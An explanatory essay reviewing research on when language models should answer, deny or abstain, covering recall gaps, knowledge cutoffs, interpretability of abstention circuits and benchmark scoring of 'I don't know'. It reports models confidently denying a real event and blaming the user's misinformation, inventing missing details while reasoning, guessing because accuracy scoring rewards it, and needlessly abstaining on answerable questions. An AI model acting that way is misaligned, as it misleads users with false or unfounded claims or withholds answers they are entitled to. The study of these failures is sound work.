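In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply ranges of probabilities to language models. They train several *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters, in different ways on the same data. An answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the adapters give it. The model commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it hasn't ruled out.

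Suppose five adapters assign "no" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.9, 0.88 and 0.45. The probability of "no" then ranges from 0.45 to 0.95, and that of "yes" from 0.05 to 0.55. Because these ranges overlap, the model returns both answers, even though the average for "no", 0.82, looks fairly confident.

Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the models still answered 65% to 71% of them, down from 87% to 92% with the original text.

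The rule measures agreement among the adapters, and they can agree without enough evidence. On a yes-or-no question, it gives an answer whenever every adapter favours the same one, even if each assigns it a probability of only 51%. The adapters were trained on the same data, so they may share a mistake. If all of them treated a highlights digest as a complete list, they would agree on an unjustified "no", and the narrow range of their probabilities would make it look well founded.

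## What a model's failure to recall shows

A doctor who doubts a chart can ask who compiled it and how. A model answering a general question without a document or a search tool has only its memory to draw on, and nothing in that memory marks which subjects it covers completely and which only partly.

### Treating memory as a database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested whether a language model could be used as a database. It found that BERT, an early Google model, could supply facts roughly as well as a knowledge base that a program had extracted from text.

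*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) objected that nobody can list what a model has stored or look up whether it contains a particular fact. A model only assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. The paper's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which gave French citizenship for the computer scientist Yann LeCun a 67% probability, Canadian citizenship 26%, and American citizenship very little. LeCun is French and American. Wikidata also missed his American citizenship and listed only the French one, but anyone could see that the entry was absent. In GPT-3, American citizenship was one of many answers with a low probability.

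GPT-3 also had no equivalent of an empty result. Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata records "no value" for his spouse. Given the words "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 continued most often with "Sara Lavington", at 21%.

Lists raise a further difficulty. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 for winners of the Turing Award, it produced two correct names and a wrong one, though there were 73 winners at the time. Someone could have looked for the rest further down the model's ranking of continuations, but true and false names would have been mixed together, with no sign of where to stop. Current models would do far better on all these examples, but their users still can't see where a recalled list should end.

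### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

A closed-world "no" assumes an exhaustive search, but a model's attempt to recall something is not exhaustive. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how much such attempts miss.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they took the text away and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, one question could ask where Oasis played its first gig, and another could ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if it answered all four correctly more often than not.

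GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Most of their failures therefore involved facts they had stored.

These results give a rough idea of r, the probability that a source would reveal a fact if it were true. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published figures imply the following recall rates:

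| Wikipedia pages | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Most-read fifth | 84% | 95% |
| Least-read fifth | 60% | 79% |

The test was strict, so a model that failed it might still have answered one of the four questions correctly. But every fact came from Wikipedia, and recall must be much worse for facts that appeared once in a local newspaper.

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the form of the question. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the time on questions in the article's direction and 74% on reversed ones. For most models, the reversed questions were no harder than the others when both were multiple-choice. A model that can't produce the name of a band may still recognise it among the options. A yes-or-no question also names the candidate, so "Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is probably a better way to search a model's memory than "Which band played its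 first gig at the Boardwalk?" Calderon and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no questions, however.

When a model recalls one true answer, that doesn't show that there are no others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only some of the answers to 45.3%. A user who applied the partial completeness assumption to Kimi K3, treating any answer it gave as the full set, would have been wrong on 46% of the questions where it recalled something correct.

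Reasoning raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were complete by 14 percentage points. But in two published examples, a model using reasoning presented one account as the consensus and left out another that it had given without reasoning. Pan and colleagues measured how complete the answers were, but not whether the models could detect that something was missing.

### The Nobel Prize and the poem

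Suppose a user asks a model whether a neighbour, Elin Tarvold, won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and whether she published a poem. The model doesn't recognise her name.

The list of physics laureates is short and famous. By the end of 2025 it included only five women, whose names appear often in newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias. If Tarvold had won before the model's training data ended, the model would almost certainly recognise her name. The prize has also been awarded in all but a few years, so a model can go through the list year by year and check for gaps, which it can't do with a ranking of continuations.

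The model is therefore justified in answering "no" if it includes a date, as in "no, not up to 2025". That answer could still be wrong if Tarvold published her physics under another surname.

Suppose a model is asked whether a particular woman has ever published a poem, and it recalls none. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who has published a poem, and hers might have appeared in a school magazine that never went online. Even if the training data included the poem, the model may not have retained a text that appeared only once. Its failure to recall a poem is therefore almost no evidence that she hasn't published one, so the answer is "unknown", even though few people ever publish a poem.

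A model can use general knowledge to tell these cases apart, without inspecting its own memory. It can reason that Nobel laureates get publicity and most poets don't. If the model included that reasoning in its answer, the user could follow it.

### Events after the training data end

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that morning why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

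ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity also rejected the question's premise. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Text from before that date could not report a capture in January 2026, so the absence of a report was not evidence either way. The US had not captured Maduro by September 2024, so the denial was true of the period the data covered, but the user was asking about the present. This is over-closure across a time boundary, the same kind of error as using a conference's main-track index to answer a question about every track.

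Without a search, the right answer was "unknown", for example "my information ends in September 2024, so I can't confirm this". The users' questions were some evidence that the event had happened. The users had the facts right, but ChatGPT suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media might explain the confusion, and Perplexity also pointed to misinformation.

Wired called the errors expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff. CJR disagrees, because these products advertise web search. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it is more likely that ChatGPT didn't search when Wired asked. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it.

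CJR is right that a search would have prevented the error. But a knowledge cutoff doesn't force a model to deny anything, so the denial was a mistake even without a search.

Search tools let a model look for reports of events after its training cutoff. If a working search the day after the capture found no report of it, a "no" would be reasonable, because an event this large would probably have been reported by then. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about something that happened ten minutes earlier. The system also has to detect that its memory might not cover the question, or it may not search at all. Wired's question contained no date, so the system couldn't use a year after 2024 as a cue to search. A safer rule would be to search whenever the answer could have changed since the cutoff.

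### Invented people and things

A model without a search tool cannot easily distinguish a real event after its training cutoff from an invented one, because its memory contains neither. Training a model to reject invented premises may therefore also make it more likely to reject real news.

Whether a model should deny that something exists depends on the list it would belong to. If a user asks about an invented chemical element called brellium, the model can answer that no element had that name as of its training cutoff, since the periodic table is short and well known. If the user asks about a brand of paint called brellium, the model should answer that it doesn't recognise the name, because saying that the paint doesn't exist would be over-closure.

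Older models made the opposite mistake and supplied details. When Razniewski and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the first woman on the moon, it named Sally Ride and other astronauts, none of whom had landed there. The list of people who have walked on the moon is also short and famous, so the model would have been justified in answering "nobody, as of 2021".

An unfamiliar personal name calls for more caution. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, was given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it filled in "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. This is a good answer because it describes what the model can recall and doesn't claim that no such person exists.

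### Recognising a name

Why did the model guess in one setting and decline in the other? Anthropic reported in 2025 that declining is Claude's default behaviour. Its researchers traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a familiar name. Their account has four steps:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
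2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, adds to this activity, and the model declines.
3. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism. The evidence comes from a few example prompts in one model, and doesn't show how often the mechanism determines the answer.

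Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal signals in language models that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing. Such signals are more likely to be common because the two studies agree.

A model can recognise a name without being able to recall the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the model's "known entity" features. When researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

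If familiarity alone decided whether a model answers, the results would depend on the wrong thing:

| Question | Justified answer | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Did Elin Tarvold win the Nobel Prize in Physics? | No, up to the cutoff | Declines: under-closure |
| Did Elin Tarvold publish a poem? | Unknown | Declines: correct |
| Did Michael Jordan win the Nobel Prize in Physics? | No, up to the cutoff | "No": correct |
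| Did Michael Jordan publish a poem? | Unknown, if the model recalls none | May answer "no": over-closure |

The last column is a prediction. Anthropic asked the model to name a sport or a paper in its examples, but a yes-or-no question about a prize may activate other features that lead the model to the right answer.

### Components that favour answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of questions: ones with no definitive answer, ones about a passage that may lack the answer, and ones that need several documents, one of which may be missing.

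They measured each model's leaning just before it produced its first word. A model gives every possible first word, or piece of a word, a score called a *logit*, and the highest-scoring one is the most probable. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest logit for a word that begins an abstention from the highest logit for any other word:

```
margin = highest logit for answering − highest logit for abstaining
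```

A margin of zero or above means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which ones they couldn't answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of the model's main components. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied upward pressure to every dial, and separately downward pressure. The dials on irrelevant components moved with the pressure, while those on relevant components resisted it. This test identified a median of 5.2% of the components as relevant. Those that promote answering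 generally come earlier in the model's processing than those that promote abstaining, so the abstention signal often arrives too late or is too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening either group changed the balance between the two kinds of error. The table shows average rates before the change and after a moderate one, of up to three times the original strength:

| Components strengthened | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
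|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting answers | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Telling a model to be more careful produces the same trade-off. A small program trained to read the components' activity decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components therefore carry information about answerability that the model's own decision does not fully reflect.

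Removing components gave less clear results. As expected, the models abstained less often without the components that promote abstaining, switching from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of the questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. But removing the components that promote answering also led mostly to more answers. The models switched to answering on 31.7% of the questions and to abstaining on only 3.4%. They also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components do more than push towards an answer.

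The margin counts every definite reply, including "no", as an answer, so it would not separate a justified "no" about the Nobel Prize from an unjustified "no" about the poem. The three sets of questions also don't vary whether a source is complete enough to justify "no", so the results concern answerability in general.

### Confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain because their confidence is low, using factual questions with four options, one of them correct.

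In one experiment, GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and got 63.7% right. Its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. It then answered the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6% of them, and 69.1% of its remaining answers were correct. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

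To test for cause and effect, the researchers needed access to a model's internal activity, so they turned to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged its internal activity over each group and took the difference between the averages.
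3. They added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions.

Without interference, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest subtraction raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest addition lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

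The experiment shows that this internal signal affects abstention. It is weaker evidence that the signal is only the model's confidence that it is right, because the researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining. Their measure of the shift in confidence also includes that probability, so it is partly linked to abstention by definition.

The model's internal activity just before it answered was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abstention depended on the model's confidence, and the activity contained no extra information about correctness that helped predict it.

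High confidence doesn't show that a negative answer is licensed. A model might be 95% confident that Tarvold has published no poem, because published poets are rare, and equally confident that she hasn't won a Nobel Prize. That is well above GPT-4o's 77%, so a rule based only on confidence would treat the two answers alike, although only the second is also supported by a complete list of winners.

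### Testing for completeness

None of these three studies shows that a model tracks completeness. Anthropic's examples varied how familiar the name was, Nguyen and colleagues varied whether the question was answerable, and Kumaran and colleagues varied confidence. Completeness may affect all three signals indirectly. A model trained on thousands of copies of the list of laureates might be more confident about who isn't on it, but the experiments didn't separate that effect from the effect of the prize's rarity.

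Researchers could test directly whether a model uses the completeness of a list by asking it two groups of questions about the same unfamiliar name. One group would cover complete, well-publicised lists, such as Nobel laureates and US presidents. The other would cover things that nobody lists in full, such as published poems and childhood pets. Researchers would have to match the groups for how likely a "yes" is, since otherwise a model could succeed just by answering "no" to anything rare. They could then look for internal activity that differs between the groups and alter it. If the model stopped answering "no" about the presidents but its confidence on other questions stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it had been using the completeness of the list.

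## How scoring rewards or penalises abstention

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Whether that threshold is too cautious or too bold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. On a test, the scoring determines this, and developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so scoring can affect how often a released model says "I don't know".

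### The confidence threshold

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, the average score for answering is:

```
c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c − L(1 − c)
```

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when c − L(1 − c) is above 0, which rearranges to:

```
c > L / (1 + L)
```

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. The table gives it for four penalties, with the average score for answering at two levels of confidence:

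| Penalty L | Threshold | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Plain accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is the case L = 0. A guess is then worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A model that knows nothing about people's birthdays can expect one point from guessing 365 of them and none from abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that on any test that marks each reply right or wrong and counts abstaining as wrong, some guess has a better expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. Their Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, was written mostly by OpenAI researchers.

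They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns apply the formula to their percentages:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would have reversed the order. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had therefore been lower because it abstained. Most of its abstentions were sensible, since guessing on nearly all of the questions it had skipped raised its correct answers by about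 6 percentage points and its errors by about 56.

### Why models learn to guess in the first place

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong guesses back to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid ones and errors, and show that any model that writes can also sort:

1. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors.
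2. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
3. Test this sorter on an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and random errors.

They then prove that poor sorting implies errors in writing:

```
share of errors written ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − V/E − δ
```

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The factor of 2 arises because each error the sorter accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the sorting test, while the model writes it with a probability above 1/E.

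Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the sorter's threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of its test. Since δ is 0, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

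The article derives a simpler bound for arbitrary facts like birthdays. A pretrained model's share of wrong answers is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Country capitals appear many times, so their bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

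Both results hold even if the training text is free of errors and includes many examples of "I don't know". But they apply to calibrated models that have only been pretrained. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and later training can move a model in that direction. The bound based on facts that appear once in the training text also assumes that no pattern links one fact to another, and it covers only one cause of error. For example, models have often invented references even though published papers are usually mentioned many times.

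### What benchmarks reward

If later training can reduce guessing, it matters how the tests that guide it score abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks on four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so a plausible but made-up answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

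The article proposes *open rubrics*, which means stating the scoring rule in the question. To test the idea, the researchers took a simple method of reducing errors and checked whether each kind of scoring would favour it. The model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows scores without and with this method:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score, told L = 0 | Score, told L = 1 |
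|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no scoring rule was stated, the method cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The method helped at every penalty tested once the rule was stated. At L = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the gains came from a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

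The models were also overconfident under the stated rule. Without the method, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to stated penalties

People rarely tell a model how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions are more realistic for this reason, but they argue that a model should be able to adjust to a stated penalty, as students do in exams, and that a test without a stated rule can't show whether it does. That is a good reason to include such tests, but a doctor who asks about penicillin without mentioning a threshold still needs the model to recognise that the stakes are high.

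Another objection is that a heavy penalty rewards useless models. At L = 9, a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten all four models above. Testing at several penalties deals with this, because the same program would score zero at L = 0, where a knowledgeable model does well.

The scoring also has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1962", which can be more useful than either an unhedged answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues say they kept their three categories simple on purpose, and they would like tests to cover hedged answers.

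Leaderboards that rank models by accuracy create an incentive to guess, but how much of today's guessing this explains is unknown. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against one method of reducing errors, but not that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

### Whether models obey a stated threshold

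Open rubrics are useful only if models can follow them. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested smaller open models and found that raising the threshold had almost no effect on how often they abstained.

Moon used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of its training, and 500 factual questions. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which gives partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Giving 75% credit has the same threshold as L = 3. In half of the prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

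| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

One line about the form of the reply greatly changed how often the models abstained, but the threshold itself had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at a 90% threshold than at a 50% one. Models sometimes abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst model.

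The flat results with the added line are easier to defend, because a model whose confidence was below 50% on nearly all its answers should abstain at every threshold in the table. When one of the models had to answer the questions it had abstained on, it got only 32% right. But in a separate test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, for example 80%, and asked whether to give it under a stated threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

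Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used graded questions to turn the reply into a probability, and gave the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%, but it depends on suitable graded questions. When Moon used questions from a different dataset, it could score worse than abstaining on every question.

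Fine-tuning one of the models on examples at two thresholds didn't teach it a general skill either. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't been trained on, and 31% at the trained threshold of 50%, though it should have answered fewer at the stricter threshold. At 75% it answered only 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 93%.

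These models are small, and stronger ones do respond to thresholds, though imprecisely. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model's abstentions depend on the penalty for an error. A tester has to vary the threshold to find out.

### AbstentionBench by type of question

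SimpleQA's questions all have known answers. AbstentionBench covers questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, whatever it knows. Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from 20 datasets and grouped them into six types:

- *Answer unknown*: nobody has an agreed answer, as with an unsolved problem.
- *Underspecified context*: the accompanying text lacks a key detail. A question about a dog's dose in milligrams per kilogram needs the dog's weight.
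- *Underspecified intent*: the question itself is unclear.
- *False premise*: the question assumes something untrue.
- *Stale*: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- *Subjective*: the answer depends on a personal view.

The 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did well at abstaining mainly on questions with no known answer. Their performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of these questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

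*TIAR* (2026) gives figures for two newer models on six of the sets. The table shows how often each abstained when it should have:

| Type | Questions about | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Unknowable facts | 100% | 96% |
| Underspecified context | People and stereotypes | 100% | 84% |
| Underspecified context | Arithmetic with missing details | 62% | 68% |
| False premise | Questionable assumptions | 56% | 59% |
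| Stale | Recently changed facts | 73% | 36% |
| Subjective | Controversies | 86% | 93% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it abstain less often when it should, by 24% on average. The abstention rate on such questions fell from 66% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 71% to 43% for Qwen 2.5 32B, while accuracy on answerable questions rose for both. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. The drop may not be inevitable, since OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained on 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

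Studies from 2026 mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares six open models with their reasoning versions. It finds a wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions and attributes this to the reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, which tests how models handle instructions to robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

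The strongest models can do much better on some tasks. *CausalDS* (2026) tests data analysis, including questions that the data can't settle. At one level, which covers the effects of interventions, GPT-6 Astra handled every such question correctly on both exams. On the easier exam, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly handled 86.7% of one kind of these questions but only 11.1% of two other kinds.

A model's abstention rate can also be a poor measure of whether it detects that an answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Most of the difference in abstention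 between these models therefore came from general caution, which a test containing only unanswerable questions would have rewarded.

### Current scores with a penalty for errors

Some widely followed tests now penalise wrong answers. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L = 1. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

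In the results from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Together with its net score, that implies wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same answers would give very different scores at other penalties:

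| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was far better at declining questions it would have got wrong. Users who can easily check answers may prefer Fable 5.1, while those who can't should prefer Carbon. Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if its prompt had stated a heavier penalty for wrong answers.

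Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the questions have changed since. By November 2026 the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra led on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

There is now less reason for Kalai and colleagues' worry that separate tests of hallucination would count for little beside the main leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' headline index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 28. Guessing on ten of those 28 would raise its index score only if at least eight of the guesses were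 right. HLE-Diamond, an exam with another 10% of the weight, is still scored only on whether the model's first answer is correct.

### Why these tests miss under-closure

None of these benchmarks reports what share of its questions should be answered "no" because a complete source doesn't list the item asked about. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test recall and supply no source, so a model could justify such a "no" only from a well-known complete list, such as the list of Nobel laureates. Most SimpleQA questions ask for a name, a date or a number, so few could have "no" as the answer.

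AbstentionBench includes source texts, but its labels record only whether the model should abstain. One of its datasets asks about research papers, and Kirichenko and colleagues expect the model to abstain whenever the paper's text can't answer the question. Suppose a paper lists every language in which its authors tested a system, and German isn't among them. The answer to "Did they test it in German?" is then "no". If the labellers marked the question unanswerable because the paper never mentions German, a model that answered "no" would lose credit for a correct answer. Nobody has counted such cases. If questions like this were labelled correctly, nothing would distinguish them from the other answerable questions.

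The benchmark also confuses "no" and "unknown" in the opposite direction, by counting some denials as abstentions. Its grading instructions count "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention because the reply rejects a false premise. Under the same instructions, ChatGPT's "That didn't happen", about the capture of Maduro, might well pass as an abstention, although it was over-closure.

A test with only answerable and unanswerable questions can't detect under-closure if every answerable question has its answer stated or derivable in the source. Take 100 charts and ask of each whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Forty charts settle the question explicitly, 40 have a partial allergy list that doesn't mention penicillin, and 20 have a complete list that doesn't mention it. One model takes completeness into account, and another answers "unknown" whenever a chart is silent:

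| How the test treats the 20 complete lists | Model that uses completeness | Model that always answers "unknown" from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Labels them unanswerable | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Labels them "no" | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In the first row, the two models give identical replies, so no penalty or formula could give them different scores. In the second, the worse model scores higher. For the same reason, the finding that most models on AbstentionBench rarely abstain when they shouldn't is not evidence that they avoid under-closure.

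Penalties for errors don't ensure that a "no" is justified either. If a test marked answers against patients' real allergies, a model that always answered "no" about penicillin would average above 0.9 at L = 9, because fewer than 1% of people are truly allergic to it. Abstaining would score higher only if L were more than 99.

### Pairing questions that differ only in completeness

A test of whether a model distinguishes complete sources from incomplete ones has to keep the question and the listed facts the same and change only whether the source is complete, as in ClosureBench and CROWN-QA. The model then can't get both versions right by guessing what is usual, because the fact in question, such as an allergy, is equally common in both. The tester should mark each answer by what the source justifies, give full credit for a justified "unknown", and count a set of versions as correct only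 if every answer in it is right.

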